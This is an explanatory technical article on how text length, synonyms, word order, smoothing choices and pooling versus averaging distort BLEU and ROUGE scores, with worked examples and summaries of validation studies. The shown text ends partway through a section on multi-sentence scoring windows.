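# How text length, synonyms and word order distort n-gram overlap scores such as BLEU and ROUGE

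## What n-gram overlap metrics count

N-gram overlap metrics score a machine-generated text by counting the word sequences it shares with a text that a person wrote for the same purpose. Researchers use them to compare translation systems, summarizers, image captioners and other programs that produce language. The two best known are BLEU, introduced in 2002 for machine translation, and ROUGE, introduced in 2004 for summarization. Both metrics split the texts into words, count the sequences that appear in both texts, and convert the counts into a score between 0 and 1, which many papers multiply by 100. The score takes very little computation and is the same on every run. It also changes for reasons that have little to do with the text's quality, such as the text's length, the choice between two synonyms, or the position of a phrase in its sentence.

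### Matching and clipping

To compute an n-gram overlap score, a program compares a machine-generated text, the *candidate*, with a *reference*, a text normally written by a person. It first splits both texts into *tokens*, which are usually words and punctuation marks. An *n-gram* is a sequence of n consecutive tokens, and n is its *order*. A unigram is a single token, and a bigram is two consecutive tokens, such as "the nurse".

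If the reference is "the nurse gave the patient a blanket" and the candidate is "the nurse gave the patient the warm blanket", seven of the candidate's eight tokens occur in the reference, all except "warm". But the candidate contains "the" three times and the reference contains it only twice. *Clipping* limits the matches for each n-gram to the number of times it occurs in the reference or, if there are several references, in the one that contains it most often. This leaves six matches. Dividing them by the candidate's eight tokens gives a unigram *modified precision* of 6/8, and dividing them by the reference's seven tokens gives a *recall* of 6/7.

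| Order | N-grams in candidate | N-grams in reference | Matches after clipping | Modified precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

*BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues) shows why clipping matters with a more extreme example than this one. Against the reference "The cat is on the mat", the candidate "the the the the the the the" has an unclipped unigram precision of 7/7, because every token occurs in the reference. Clipping lowers the score to 2/7, because "the" occurs only twice in the reference.

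All these counts depend on what the program treats as a token. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) describes an evaluation server for image captions that strips out punctuation and does not reduce words to their stems, so "blanket" and "blankets" are different tokens. A program that keeps punctuation will give the same two texts a different score. Readers of a paper often cannot tell which kind of program produced its scores. Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation*, reviewed 110 papers from 2023 and found no implementation details in 63.6% of those that used BLEU.

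### The BLEU formula

BLEU starts from the modified precision for each order n, with the counts pooled over a whole test set:

$$p_n=\frac{\sum_{C}\sum_{g}\min\left(h_g(C),\ \max_j h_g(R_j)\right)}{\sum_{C}\sum_{g}h_g(C)}$$

Here C runs over all the candidates, g runs over the distinct n-grams of order n, h_g(C) is the number of times g occurs in C, and the R_j are the references for that candidate. Taking the minimum clips the counts. BLEU is a *corpus-level* score because the numerator and denominator are each summed over all the candidates before the division. Applying the formula to a single text gives a *sentence-level* score.

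Precision on its own favours very short candidates. Papineni and colleagues give the example of a candidate that consists only of "of the", which can reach a perfect unigram and bigram precision against full-sentence references. The textbook cure is to bring in recall, and they turned it down for a reason specific to multiple references. If three references read "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do", then "I always invariably perpetually do" recalls more reference words than "I always do" and is a worse translation. They used a *brevity penalty* instead:

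$$BP=\min\left(1,\ e^{\,1-r/c}\right)$$

The symbol c is the total length of the candidates in tokens, and r is the total length of the references, taking for each candidate the reference closest to it in length. The penalty is a factor of 1 when c is at least r, and it shrinks as c falls below r. Candidates that run too long get no separate penalty, since their surplus tokens already lower the precision. The full score is

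$$\text{BLEU}=BP\cdot\prod_{n=1}^{N}p_n^{\,w_n}$$

where N is the highest order counted and the weights w_n add up to one. The standard setting is N = 4 with every weight at 1/4, which turns the product into the geometric mean of the four precisions, that is, the fourth root of their ordinary product. Papineni and colleagues chose this mean, which they computed by averaging logarithms, because precision falls off roughly exponentially as the order rises, so that in a plain average the unigrams would swamp the rest. For the nurse and the blanket, the fourth root of 0.75 × 0.57 × 0.50 × 0.40 is about 0.54, and since c = 8 exceeds r = 7 the brevity penalty is 1. BLEU is therefore 0.54. Labels such as BLEU-1 and BLEU-2 mean that N stops at 1 or 2. Because the precisions multiply, a single zero among them makes the whole score zero.

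### ROUGE-N and ROUGE-L

ROUGE stands for "Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation", and its basic version changes the denominator:

$$\text{ROUGE-N}=\frac{\sum_{j}\sum_{g}\min\left(h_g(C),\ h_g(R_j)\right)}{\sum_{j}\sum_{g}h_g(R_j)}$$

The symbols mean the same as before, and the formula now applies to one candidate C. With one reference, ROUGE-N is the number of clipped matches, as in BLEU, divided by the number of n-grams in the reference. In the example, ROUGE-1 is 6/7 and ROUGE-2 is 4/6. Recall suits summaries because the concern is that the system left out something the human summarizer thought worth including. It also rewards overlong candidates, so many papers report *F1*, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R). For the unigrams above, F1 is 0.80. Readers need to know whether a paper's "ROUGE-1 score" is recall or F1.

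ROUGE-L drops fixed-length n-grams. It uses the longest common subsequence, the longest list of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Writing L for its length and |R| and |C| for the lengths of reference and candidate,

$$R_L=\frac{L}{|R|},\qquad P_L=\frac{L}{|C|},\qquad \text{ROUGE-L}=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,R_L P_L}{R_L+\beta^2 P_L}$$

The number β sets how much recall counts relative to precision. The formula is F1 when β = 1. Chen and colleagues set β to 1.2, which gives recall more weight. In the example, the longest common subsequence is "the nurse gave the patient blanket", which has six tokens, and F1 is again 0.80. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L differ when the word order changes. "The patient gave the nurse a blanket" contains every token of the reference and gets a perfect ROUGE-1. Its longest common subsequence with the reference is only five tokens, so its ROUGE-L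 is 5/7, or 0.71, which is still fairly high for a sentence that reverses who gave the blanket and who received it.

### What the inventors wanted

Papineni and colleagues proposed BLEU because human evaluation of translations took weeks or months, while developers who changed their systems daily needed to know which changes to discard. They called it an "understudy" for human judges, for use when evaluations had to be quick or frequent. In a footnote, they said that BLEU needs to match human judgement only when averaged over a test corpus. They gave the example of a system that writes "East Asian economy", which loses heavily on the longer n-grams if all the references say "economy of East Asia". They argued that such effects cancel out because every system is scored against the same references, which several translators with different styles wrote.

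"BLEU: a Method for Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation" compared BLEU scores with human ratings for five "systems" translating Chinese news into English, three of them commercial programs and two of them human translators. BLEU scored each system on 500 sentences with two references each. Ten native speakers of English and ten native speakers of Chinese rated a sample of the output from 1 to 5. BLEU's correlation with the average ratings was 0.99 for the English speakers and 0.96 for the Chinese speakers. But each correlation rests on five points, and a high coefficient was easy to get because the two humans (0.19 and 0.26 on BLEU) scored far above the three machines (0.05 to 0.09). It is more impressive that BLEU ranked the two closest machines, at 0.083 and 0.093, in the same order as the judges.

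Chin-Yew Lin's ROUGE (2004) was a similar substitute for human judges of summaries. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) tabulates how the inventors of each popular metric first tested it. For BLEU and ROUGE, it lists only a comparison of whole systems.

### Into shorter texts with fewer references

Papineni and colleagues suggested that BLEU could be adapted to summaries and similar tasks, and researchers in other fields soon adopted it. The 2015 image caption server reported BLEU-1 to BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L, among other metrics, for every submitted system. Its designers collected five reference captions for each image and asked the writers for at least eight words, which is only enough for five 4-grams. Researchers also adopted these metrics for data-to-text generation, which turns records such as weather readings into sentences, and for question answering,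 where an answer may be a few words long. Oliva and colleagues find that BLEU and ROUGE are used even for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, where the main concern is whether the answer is true to those documents.

Caption datasets have plenty of references, but Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) note in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* that older datasets typically provide only one per item. They think this is part of why the old metrics persist, since a quick overlap count is convenient when there is a single reference. Of the 3,334 text-generation papers from 2020 to 2025 that they examined, about 95% used automatic metrics, and BLEU was the most frequent one for both dialogue and translation. By 2025, 46% of papers also used an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to rate or compare texts, mostly alongside the older scores. In medicine, *Natural Language Generation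 in Healthcare* (2025) reports that 74 of 113 studies used ROUGE and 60 used BLEU.

### Validation by correlation

An overlap score can replace human judgments only if it agrees with them. To *validate* a metric, researchers collect human ratings for a set of texts, compute the metric on the same texts, and calculate how strongly the two correlate. The usual measure is Pearson's correlation coefficient, which is 1 when a plot of scores against ratings forms a rising straight line, −1 when the line falls, and 0 when there is no linear relation. Spearman's coefficient is the same calculation applied to ranks instead of the values themselves.

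A great deal depends on what counts as a point. Suppose m systems each write a text for each of n inputs, and let X hold the human ratings and Y the metric's scores. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) gives the two standard calculations, which in slightly different notation are

$$r_{\text{text}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{corr}(X_i,Y_i),\qquad r_{\text{system}}=\operatorname{corr}(\bar X,\bar Y)$$

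For the *text-level* correlation, the researcher computes one coefficient for each input i from the ratings X_i and scores Y_i of its m outputs, then averages the coefficients. For the *system-level* correlation, the researcher averages each system's ratings and scores over all the inputs, then computes one coefficient from the m pairs of averages.

System-level and text-level correlations can even have opposite signs. Suppose people rate systems A, B and C at 2, 3 and 4 on each of three inputs. On one input the metric gives them 0.10, 0.40 and 0.70, a correlation of 1 with the ratings. On each of the other two it gives 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20, a correlation of −1. The systems' average scores are 0.23, 0.30 and 0.37, so the system-level correlation is 1, but the text-level correlation is (1 − 1 − 1)/3, or −0.33. This metric would help someone choose between the three systems, but it would do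 worse than chance at identifying bad individual texts.

Real results are less extreme, but the gap is in the same direction. *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (2017) compares 21 metrics on data-to-text systems and finds that they only weakly reflect human judgements of individual outputs but perform reliably at system level. Chen and colleagues warned users of their server that BLEU does poorly on single sentences, where longer n-grams rarely match. The broadest check is *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018), which gathered 284 correlations from 34 papers. Reiter concludes that they support using BLEU for its original purpose, diagnostic evaluation of translation systems, but not outside translation or for individual texts.

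Most people who report these scores don't check them against human judgments. In the sample that Schmidtová and colleagues annotated, 98 papers used automatic metrics and 53 of those also included a human evaluation, but only a small minority examined whether the two agreed.

### Why validation studies disagree

*Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (Gatt and Krahmer, 2018) collects several studies that compare metrics with human ratings, and their results differ widely. In weather-forecast experiments by Reiter and Belz, correlations between the two ranged from 0.3 to 0.87, depending on the version of the metric and on whether the judges' comparison included the reference texts. For paraphrases, Stent and colleagues found that metrics correlated with adequacy (whether the text keeps the meaning) but not with fluency. For simplified Wikipedia articles, Wubben and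 colleagues found that BLEU had a low positive correlation with fluency and a very low negative correlation with adequacy.

Gatt and Krahmer name four things that could explain the conflict:

- **Text length.** Shorter texts are likely to get lower n-gram scores.
- **N-gram order.** Many captioning studies report BLEU-1. Longer n-grams are harder to match, though they capture more of the syntax and are arguably a better sign of fluency.
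- **Near-synonyms and word order.** A candidate may say what the reference says with a slightly different word, or with the same words in a slightly different order, and lose matches for it.
- **Too few references.** Many of the metrics expect several references per item. Captioning datasets usually have around five, and weather reports and restaurant recommendations often do not.

The survey bases its list of four causes on other people's studies and contains no experiment that separates them. It also doesn't explain why lower scores would lower the correlation, since a correlation coefficient does not change if every score drops by the same amount. Short texts or a single reference distort a comparison only when they affect some texts or systems more than others, for instance when one system shares the reference writer's vocabulary and another uses synonyms. Papineni and colleagues relied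 on a large test set and a mix of translators to even out these differences, but a small test set with one reference per item offers much less of either.

Oliva and colleagues suggest three possible causes besides these four. The first is the quality of the systems being compared, since overlap metrics are better at spotting a poor system than at ranking good ones. The second is the raters' expertise, and the third is what they were asked to rate. In Reiter and Belz's experiments, the metrics correlated significantly with judgements of clarity and much less with judgements of accuracy. Two studies could therefore use the same texts and the same metric and still get different results if raters judged a forecast's readability in one and its accuracy in the other.

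## Scoring short texts: zero counts, averaging and smoothing

Gatt and Krahmer list text length first among the causes, and it is the only one that arithmetic alone can explain. Changing one word removes more than one match, because every longer n-gram that contains the word also fails to match. A short text has few of these longer n-grams to begin with.

### What one changed word costs

Suppose a candidate copies its reference word for word except in one place. Both texts have L tokens, all of them different, so no n-gram can match somewhere else by luck, and the equal lengths keep the brevity penalty at 1. An n-gram can start at any token except the last n − 1, so a text of L tokens has L − n + 1 n-grams of order n. If the changed word has at least n − 1 words on each side, exactly n of these n-grams contain it: one has it in first place, one in second place, and so on. The other L − 2n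 + 1 still match, and the precision is

$$p_n=\frac{L-2n+1}{L-n+1}$$

For all four orders to follow this formula, the changed word needs three words on each side, which takes at least seven tokens. Most factors cancel when the four precisions are multiplied, which leaves

$$\text{BLEU-4}=\left(\frac{(L-5)(L-7)}{L(L-2)}\right)^{1/4}$$

| Tokens | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
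| 40 | 39/40 | 37/39 | 35/38 | 33/37 | 0.934 |
| 20 | 19/20 | 17/19 | 15/18 | 13/17 | 0.858 |
| 12 | 11/12 | 9/11 | 7/10 | 5/9 | 0.735 |
| 8 | 7/8 | 5/7 | 3/6 | 1/5 | 0.500 |
| 7 | 6/7 | 4/6 | 2/5 | 0/4 | 0 |

In a long text of L tokens, the loss is close to 2.5/L, because the changed word breaks one unigram, two bigrams, three trigrams and four 4-grams, an average of 2.5. At 40 tokens the estimate is 0.063 and the true loss is 0.066. Below about ten tokens, the loss grows much faster than the estimate. At seven tokens the score drops to zero, because all four 4-grams contain the changed middle word.

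Part of the difference is fair, since one wrong word in seven is a higher error rate than one in twenty. But length matters even when the error rate is the same. A 21-word text with changed words in positions 4, 11 and 18 also has one wrong word in seven. Its 1-gram to 4-gram precisions are 18/21, 14/20, 10/19 and 6/18, and its BLEU-4 is 0.570. If the same text is split after words 7 and 14, each piece has seven words with the middle one changed. Scored separately, all three pieces get 0, because every 4-gram that matched in the full text ran across one of the splits.

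The position of the changed word also matters. A changed word at the end of a seven-word text breaks only one n-gram of each order, so the precisions are 6/7, 5/6, 4/5 and 3/4, and BLEU-4 is 0.809. The same synonym can therefore lower the score of a seven-word sentence to 0 or only to 0.809, depending on where it falls. Several synonyms in one sentence lower the score further.

ROUGE-N uses the same fractions but scores each order separately, so a zero at one order does not affect the others. The seven-word text with its middle word changed scores 0.86 on ROUGE-1, 0.67 on ROUGE-2 and 0.86 on ROUGE-L. The 20-word text scores 0.95, 0.89 and 0.95. Short texts lose more here too, but none of these scores drops to zero.

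BLEU can also give a near miss the same zero as a failure. *Early evidence of how LLMs outperform traditional systems on OCR/HTR tasks* (2025), a study of programs that transcribe historical records, gives the example "arrêté Le vingt et un Novembre 1919", in which only "1919" matches the reference. The 1- to 4-gram precisions are 1/7, 0, 0 and 0, so BLEU is 0. A line with six of its seven words right can also score 0.

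### Seven ways to smooth a zero

Smoothing replaces the zero with a small positive number. *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU* (Chen and Cherry, 2014) compares seven ways of doing this, three of them new. The methods are easiest to follow on the seven-word text from the table, which has precisions of 6/7, 4/6, 2/5 and 0/4.

Method 1 replaces a match count of zero with a small constant, 0.1 in their experiments, so the last precision becomes 0.1/4. Method 2, which comes from Lin and Och, adds one to both the matches and the total for orders 2 to 4, giving precisions of 6/7, 5/7, 3/6 and 1/5. Method 3, often called exponential smoothing, comes from the official scoring script of NIST, the US standards institute. It gives the first order without matches a count of 1/2, the next 1/4, and so on, so the last precision here is 1/8.

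Method 4 works like method 3 but fills in a smaller count for shorter candidates (ln 7 ÷ 5, or 0.39, for seven tokens), because Chen and Cherry worried that small denominators inflate the precision of short texts. Method 5 averages the match count at each order with the counts at the orders above and below it. Method 6, from Gao and He, assumes that precision falls by the same ratio from each order to the next, and pulls the precisions for orders 3 and 4 towards the values that ratio predicts. Method 7 applies method 4 and then method 5.

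Chen and Cherry tested which method agreed best with human judges. They used pairs of translations from WMT, an annual machine translation evaluation, and the judges had preferred one translation in each pair. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs the metric ranks in the same order as the judges, minus the number it ranks in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. A pair with tied scores counts as half in each order. Choosing at random would give a τ of 0 on average.

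| Method | Score of the 7-word text | τ, into English | τ, out of English |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 0 | 0.165 | 0.119 |
| 1. Zero becomes 0.1 | 0.275 | 0.224 | 0.178 |
| 2. Add one | 0.497 | 0.226 | 0.180 |
| 3. Exponential | 0.411 | 0.224 | 0.178 |
| 4. Exponential, scaled by length | 0.386 | 0.228 | 0.181 |
| 5. Average of neighbouring orders | 0.428 | 0.234 | 0.184 |
| 6. Guess from lower orders | 0.463 | 0.230 | 0.182 |
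| 7. Method 4, then method 5 | 0.462 | 0.236 | 0.187 |

Smoothing raises the share of pairs on which the scores agree with the judges from 58% to between 61% and 62% for translations into English, and from 56% to 59% for translations out of English. Some of this gain probably comes from breaking ties, because without smoothing every candidate that lacks a matching 4-gram has the same score. Even the best method disagrees with the judges on 38% of the pairs translated into English. The choice among the seven methods changes the agreement by little more than half a percentage point, although it can change the score of the seven-word text from 0.275 to 0.497. Smoothing is therefore worth using when scoring single sentences, and the choice of method hardly matters for agreement, but two sentence-level scores are comparable only if both used the same method.

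Smoothing also distinguishes between texts that would otherwise both score zero. With method 3, the transcribed line with one word right scores 0.07 before any brevity penalty, compared with 0.41 for the text with six words right.

### Answers of fewer than four words

A three-word answer that matches its reference perfectly has three unigrams, two bigrams and one trigram, all correct, but no 4-grams. Its 4-gram precision is 0/0, so BLEU-4 is undefined, and programs handle this case differently.

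Lee, Li and colleagues' *Source code for nltk.translate.bleu_score* shows that NLTK, a Python library for language processing, applies no smoothing by default. It treats 0/0 as 0/1, replaces the zero with the smallest ordinary positive floating-point number, and prints a warning. sacreBLEU, a tool built to make BLEU scores reproducible, applies exponential smoothing by default. In sacrebleu's *bleu.py*, however, the smoothing step never reaches an order for which the candidate has no n-grams, so a candidate that short scores 0 even if it matches the reference exactly.

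| Setting | Score of a perfect three-word answer |
|---|---|
| NLTK, default | about 10⁻⁷⁷ |
| NLTK, method 1 | 0.56 |
| NLTK, method 2 | 0.84 |
| NLTK, automatic reweighting | 1 |
| sacreBLEU, default | 0 |
| sacreBLEU, method 2 ("add-k") | 1 |
| sacreBLEU, effective order | 1 |

The sacreBLEU figures are on a scale from 0 to 1, although the tool reports scores from 0 to 100. Method 2 gives different results in the two programs because NLTK changes the total of zero to 1 before adding 1.

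*Effective order* means that the program averages over only those orders for which the candidate has n-grams, so a three-word answer gets BLEU-3 and a one-word answer gets BLEU-1. An order that has n-grams but no matches stays in the average, although the comments in the code describe the option as dropping the orders where precision is 0. The seven-word text has four 4-grams, none of which match, so its score is 0.411 with or without effective order. NLTK's automatic reweighting has the same effect as effective order for candidates under four tokens.

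Effective order removes the penalty on short answers when they are perfect, but not when they contain errors. With exponential smoothing, a three-word answer whose last word is wrong scores 0.55, while the seven-word text with the same fault scores 0.81. Effective order also makes an average over answers of mixed lengths a little hard to interpret, because the scores come from several different metrics.

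Effective order is off by default, and sacreBLEU logs a recommendation to switch it on when someone uses its BLEU class to score a single sentence. Hugging Face's *sacrebleu*, a wrapper around the tool, also leaves it off but states that it should be on for sentence-level scores. Exponential smoothing is still the default in version 2.5.1, as *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025) confirms. Readers can check both settings in the signature that sacreBLEU prints next to each score, where "eff:no" means effective order was off and "smooth:exp" means exponential smoothing was used.

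NLTK prints no such signature, but some scores show how smoothing was set. Sentence scores around 10⁻⁷⁸ or 10⁻¹⁵⁵ mean that nobody chose a smoothing method. Scores above 1 point to method 5 or 7. In NLTK's code, Lee and colleagues average the precisions of neighbouring orders, whereas Chen and Cherry average the match counts, and a perfect long candidate gets 1.12 with NLTK's method 5. NLTK's method 4 also replaces a zero count with half the value given by the formula in the original article, so the seven-word text scores 0.32 instead of 0.39.

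### Pooling counts or averaging scores

Papineni and colleagues needed no smoothing because they pooled the counts of a whole test set, in which at least one sentence almost always has a matching 4-gram. The pooled score differs from the average of the sentence scores, sometimes by a lot. One example is a test set made up of the seven-word and 20-word texts from the first table, each with one word changed.

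| Order | 7-word text | 20-word text | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6/7 | 19/20 | 25/27 |
| 2 | 4/6 | 17/19 | 21/25 |
| 3 | 2/5 | 15/18 | 17/23 |
| 4 | 0/4 | 13/17 | 13/21 |
| BLEU-4 | 0 | 0.858 | 0.772 |

The mean of the two sentence scores is 0.429 and the pooled score is 0.772. One reason is the weighting. Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2024), in *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*, show that a pooled precision is itself an average of the sentence precisions, with each sentence weighted by its share of the n-grams. If text i has m_i matches among w_i n-grams, then

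$$\frac{\sum_i m_i}{\sum_i w_i}=\sum_i\left(\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}\right)\frac{m_i}{w_i}$$

An ordinary mean gives every text the same weight. Weighting the two BLEU scores by length, 7 to 20, raises the mean from 0.429 to 0.635. The rest of the gap to the pooled score of 0.772 comes from the short text's zero. That text scores zero because none of its 4-grams match, even though some of its shorter n-grams do. Pooling counts those 4-grams as four misses out of 21.

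Averaging sometimes gives a higher score than pooling. In an example from the NLTK documentation with an 18-word and an 11-word candidate, the pooled score is 0.592 and the mean is 0.622. The mean is higher because the shorter candidate is the better one.

Pooling also has a drawback. Chiang, DeNeefe and colleagues, in *Decomposability of Translation Metrics for Improved Evaluation and Efficient Algorithms*, point out that a pooled BLEU score does not always rise when one sentence improves or fall when one gets worse. The brevity penalty compares total lengths, so surplus words in one translation offset missing words in another. They trained one translation system for newswire, one for weblogs and one for both. Each specialist beat the general system on its own genre, yet on the combined test set the general system scored one BLEU point higher than the two specialists together. When they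 let a system skip whole sentences, it left out 8–10% of its input with no significant decrease in BLEU. Add-one smoothing doesn't help here, as they note, because zero counts aren't the cause.

Chen and Cherry also computed a score for each system by averaging its sentence scores, weighted by reference length. These averages had a slightly higher Pearson correlation with human rankings than pooled BLEU did, even without smoothing. For translations into English, the correlation was 0.754 to 0.766 for the averages and 0.720 for pooled BLEU. For translations out of English, it was 0.715 to 0.734 for the averages and 0.712 for pooled BLEU. Rank correlations barely differed between the two methods.

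Cavalin and colleagues report a far bigger difference between pooling and averaging, and tell researchers to stop pooling. Across translation systems from WMT 2023, they find that pooled BLEU has a correlation of 0.425 with detailed human error ratings, while the mean of sentence scores has a correlation of 0.776. With a second kind of human rating, the correlations are −0.006 and 0.729.

These results are hard to believe. As a third method, the study draws 1,000 random samples of 1,000 translations for each system, computes pooled BLEU on each sample, and averages the results. That average is still pooled BLEU, so it should be very close to the pooled score of the full test set, but the two have means of 0.43 and 0.29 and correlate at only 0.53. The study also finds that pooled scores from whole test sets are about as informative as scores from a single sentence. It treats this as a property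 of pooling, but a sum over hundreds of sentences cannot behave like one sentence. An error in the scoring program, such as counting only one sentence per system, would produce exactly this pattern. If so, the resampled scores are the real pooled scores, and averaging sentence scores is only slightly better than pooling on the error ratings, with a correlation of 0.776 against 0.762. On the second kind of rating, averaging is still clearly better, at 0.729 against 0.456. For chrF, a similar metric that counts characters instead of words, the two methods are within 0.01 of each other on both kinds of rating.

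The evidence doesn't settle whether to pool or average, so the choice depends on what the score is for. Pooling suits a comparison of whole translation systems on a large test set, especially with published BLEU scores, nearly all of which are pooled. Averaging suits a set of separate short answers, captions or notes in which each one counts equally. It is also the only option for anyone who needs a score for each text, whether to find the bad ones or to calculate a standard deviation. But the average depends on the smoothing method. Without smoothing, an average over short texts mostly measures how many of them contain at least one matching 4-gram. If every candidate in the set is shorter than four words, pooling fails too, because there are no 4-grams to pool.

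Cavalin and colleagues found that only ten of 341 translation papers from 2020 to 2023 that used BLEU stated how they had combined the sentences.

### Training a system on smoothed scores

Some researchers use sentence-level BLEU to train systems as well as to grade them. The statistical translation systems of the early 2010s scored each possible translation with a weighted sum of component scores, and developers *tuned* the weights to maximize BLEU on a sample of texts. One popular tuning method, pairwise ranking optimization (PRO), compares pairs of candidate translations for the same sentence, so it needs a score for each sentence. It used BLEU+1, which adds one to the matches and totals at every n-gram order.

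Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2012), in *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations*, investigated why systems tuned for sentence-level BLEU+1 wrote translations that were too short. Part of their explanation is that BLEU+1 smooths the n-gram precisions but not the brevity penalty. Adding one match and one n-gram at every order amounts to assuming that the candidate and the reference share one more word than they do. The reference should then be one word longer too, but the brevity penalty still uses its old length. Smoothing therefore raises precision without changing the penalty, which reduces the relative disadvantage of a short translation.

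The effect on a single sentence is small. Suppose a 12-word candidate has one changed word in the middle. If the system leaves out the last word, which was correct, BLEU falls from 0.735 to 0.641, a loss of 12.8%, and BLEU+1 falls from 0.761 to 0.671, a loss of 11.8%. Adding one therefore slightly reduces the penalty for leaving out a correct word, but it also reduces what a system gains by leaving out a wrong one, so the experiments support the claim more than this argument does.

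Their second explanation is that a method that handles one sentence at a time cannot account for the overall length. A translation that runs long loses precision and gains nothing in return, even when a few extra words would make up for a shortfall in other sentences. Each sentence therefore ends up slightly short, and the shortfalls add up.

Nakov and colleagues tested both explanations on Arabic-to-English translation. The NIST data have four references per sentence, and the IWSLT data, which are transcribed talks, have one. In the reversed version, they swapped the tuning and test sets. The table gives the ratio of output length to reference length on the tuning set, with the change in test BLEU in brackets.

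| Score used for tuning | NIST | IWSLT | IWSLT reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-level BLEU+1 | 0.981 | 0.958 | 0.952 |
| Sentence-level BLEU, no smoothing | 0.987 (+0.13) | 0.970 (+0.12) | 0.953 (+0.04) |
| BLEU+1 with a smoothed brevity penalty | 0.988 (+0.20) | 0.987 (+0.04) | 0.991 (+0.65) |
| Pooled BLEU | 1.000 (+0.14) | 1.000 (−0.14) | 1.000 (+0.29) |

Smoothing the brevity penalty along with the precisions removes most of the shortfall on the IWSLT data. Dropping smoothing altogether helps much less, so smoothing cannot be the whole cause. Only pooled BLEU gives exactly the right length on all three. A reverse test used MIRA, a tuning method that normally uses pooled statistics and has no length problem. When given sentence-level BLEU+1, MIRA also produced short translations, with length ratios from 0.974 to 0.986. The gains in test BLEU are modest and uneven, partly because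 a test set can need longer or shorter translations than the tuning set.

Chen and Cherry tuned translation systems with each of the seven smoothing methods and with no smoothing, then compared the systems' BLEU scores. They found no significant differences in systems with few component scores. In systems with nearly 7,000 component scores, method 7 beat no smoothing by 0.1 or 0.2 BLEU points in three of four tests and lost by 0.2 in the fourth. They say it is difficult to draw conclusions from this. They did not report how long the translations were, so their results are not evidence for or against Nakov and colleagues' finding.

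Statistical systems of this kind are now rare, but sentence-level BLEU is still used as a training signal. *TensorBLEU* (2025) describes a program that computes it quickly on graphics processors, for use as a per-sentence reward during training. It offers smoothing methods 1, 2 and 3, and calls the pooled score "less useful" for this purpose. The length effect seen in 2012 may not be the same size in neural models. But the imbalance comes from the formula, so it is present whatever model is being trained, and the ratio of output length to reference length is easy to monitor during training.

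### Replacing the geometric mean

Smoothing is necessary only because BLEU multiplies its four precisions, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. An arithmetic mean avoids this. The seven-word text gets (6/7 + 4/6 + 2/5 + 0)/4, or 0.481, and the eight-word text gets 0.572, a difference of 0.091 where BLEU falls from 0.5 to 0. Papineni and colleagues had rejected the plain average because the unigrams would dominate it.

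*BLEU Deconstructed* (Song, Cohn and Specia, 2013) tested an arithmetic mean in place of BLEU's geometric mean on 10,278 pairs of translated sentences that human judges had ranked. BLEU with add-one smoothing had a τ of 0.212. The arithmetic mean raised this to 0.229 with the same smoothing and to 0.235 without it, a gain of about one more pair in a hundred ranked as the judges had ranked it. Using recall instead of precision and dropping the brevity penalty raised τ to 0.246, and shorter n-grams raised it further. The arithmetic mean had almost no advantage in ranking whole systems, with an average rank correlation of 0.801 compared with 0.796 for standard BLEU. This would be expected if the geometric mean does harm through zero counts, which pooling counts across sentences has already removed.

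Song and colleagues also tuned a German-to-English system on each version of BLEU and asked people on a crowdsourcing site to rank the translations. Translations from the system tuned on the arithmetic-mean version ranked above those from the system tuned on standard BLEU in 31% of comparisons and below them in 27%. They call this difference significant at p < 0.07, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. The result is based on the 143 rankings that passed their quality checks.

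Lee (2018), in *Natural Language Generation for Electronic Health Records*, had even shorter texts to score. The study trained a model to write *chief complaints*, the brief notes that say why a patient has come to an emergency department, such as "heat stroke hypertension". A three-word reference like that one can never match a 4-gram, however good the candidate is. Lee considered smoothing, but found the methods ad hoc and hard to transfer to ROUGE, and proposed a different count:

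1. Limit the highest order to the length of the shorter text, if that is below four.
2. List the distinct n-grams of all orders up to that limit in each text.
3. Divide the number of shared n-grams by the size of the candidate's list for precision, or of the reference's list for recall.
4. Average the results over all the texts.

When all the orders are combined in one fraction, a zero at order 4 lowers the score but doesn't make it zero. The seven-word text gets 12/22, or 0.545, and a perfect three-word answer gets 1. One of Lee's examples pairs the reference "cerebral infarction due to unspecified o lusion or stenosis extremity weakness stroke" with the candidate "altered mental status unspecified cerebral infarction unspecified". BLEU-4 is 0 because no trigram matches, while Lee's method gives a precision of 4/21, or 0.19.

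The design is sensible, and the limit in step 1 depends on the shorter of the two texts, whereas effective order depends only on the candidate. But Lee used the method to choose between ways of generating text and did not compare it with human ratings, so there is no evidence that it tracks quality better than smoothed BLEU. It also cannot help when the texts share no words. Lee mentions "od" and "overdose", which mean the same to a nurse but score 0 on every n-gram metric.

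### Whether longer spans help

Scoring several sentences together gets rid of the zeros. Dahan, Bawden and Yvon (2026), in *MetaDocEval*, tested whether it also makes the scores more reliable for machine translation. They took translations from English into French, Spanish and German by two systems, made altered copies with known faults, and checked how often each of eight metrics gave the original the higher score. Random guessing would be right half the time. They scored the texts in overlapping windows of one, three, six or nine sentences and averaged the window scores for each document. For BLEU, they joined the sentences in each window and scored them as one text.

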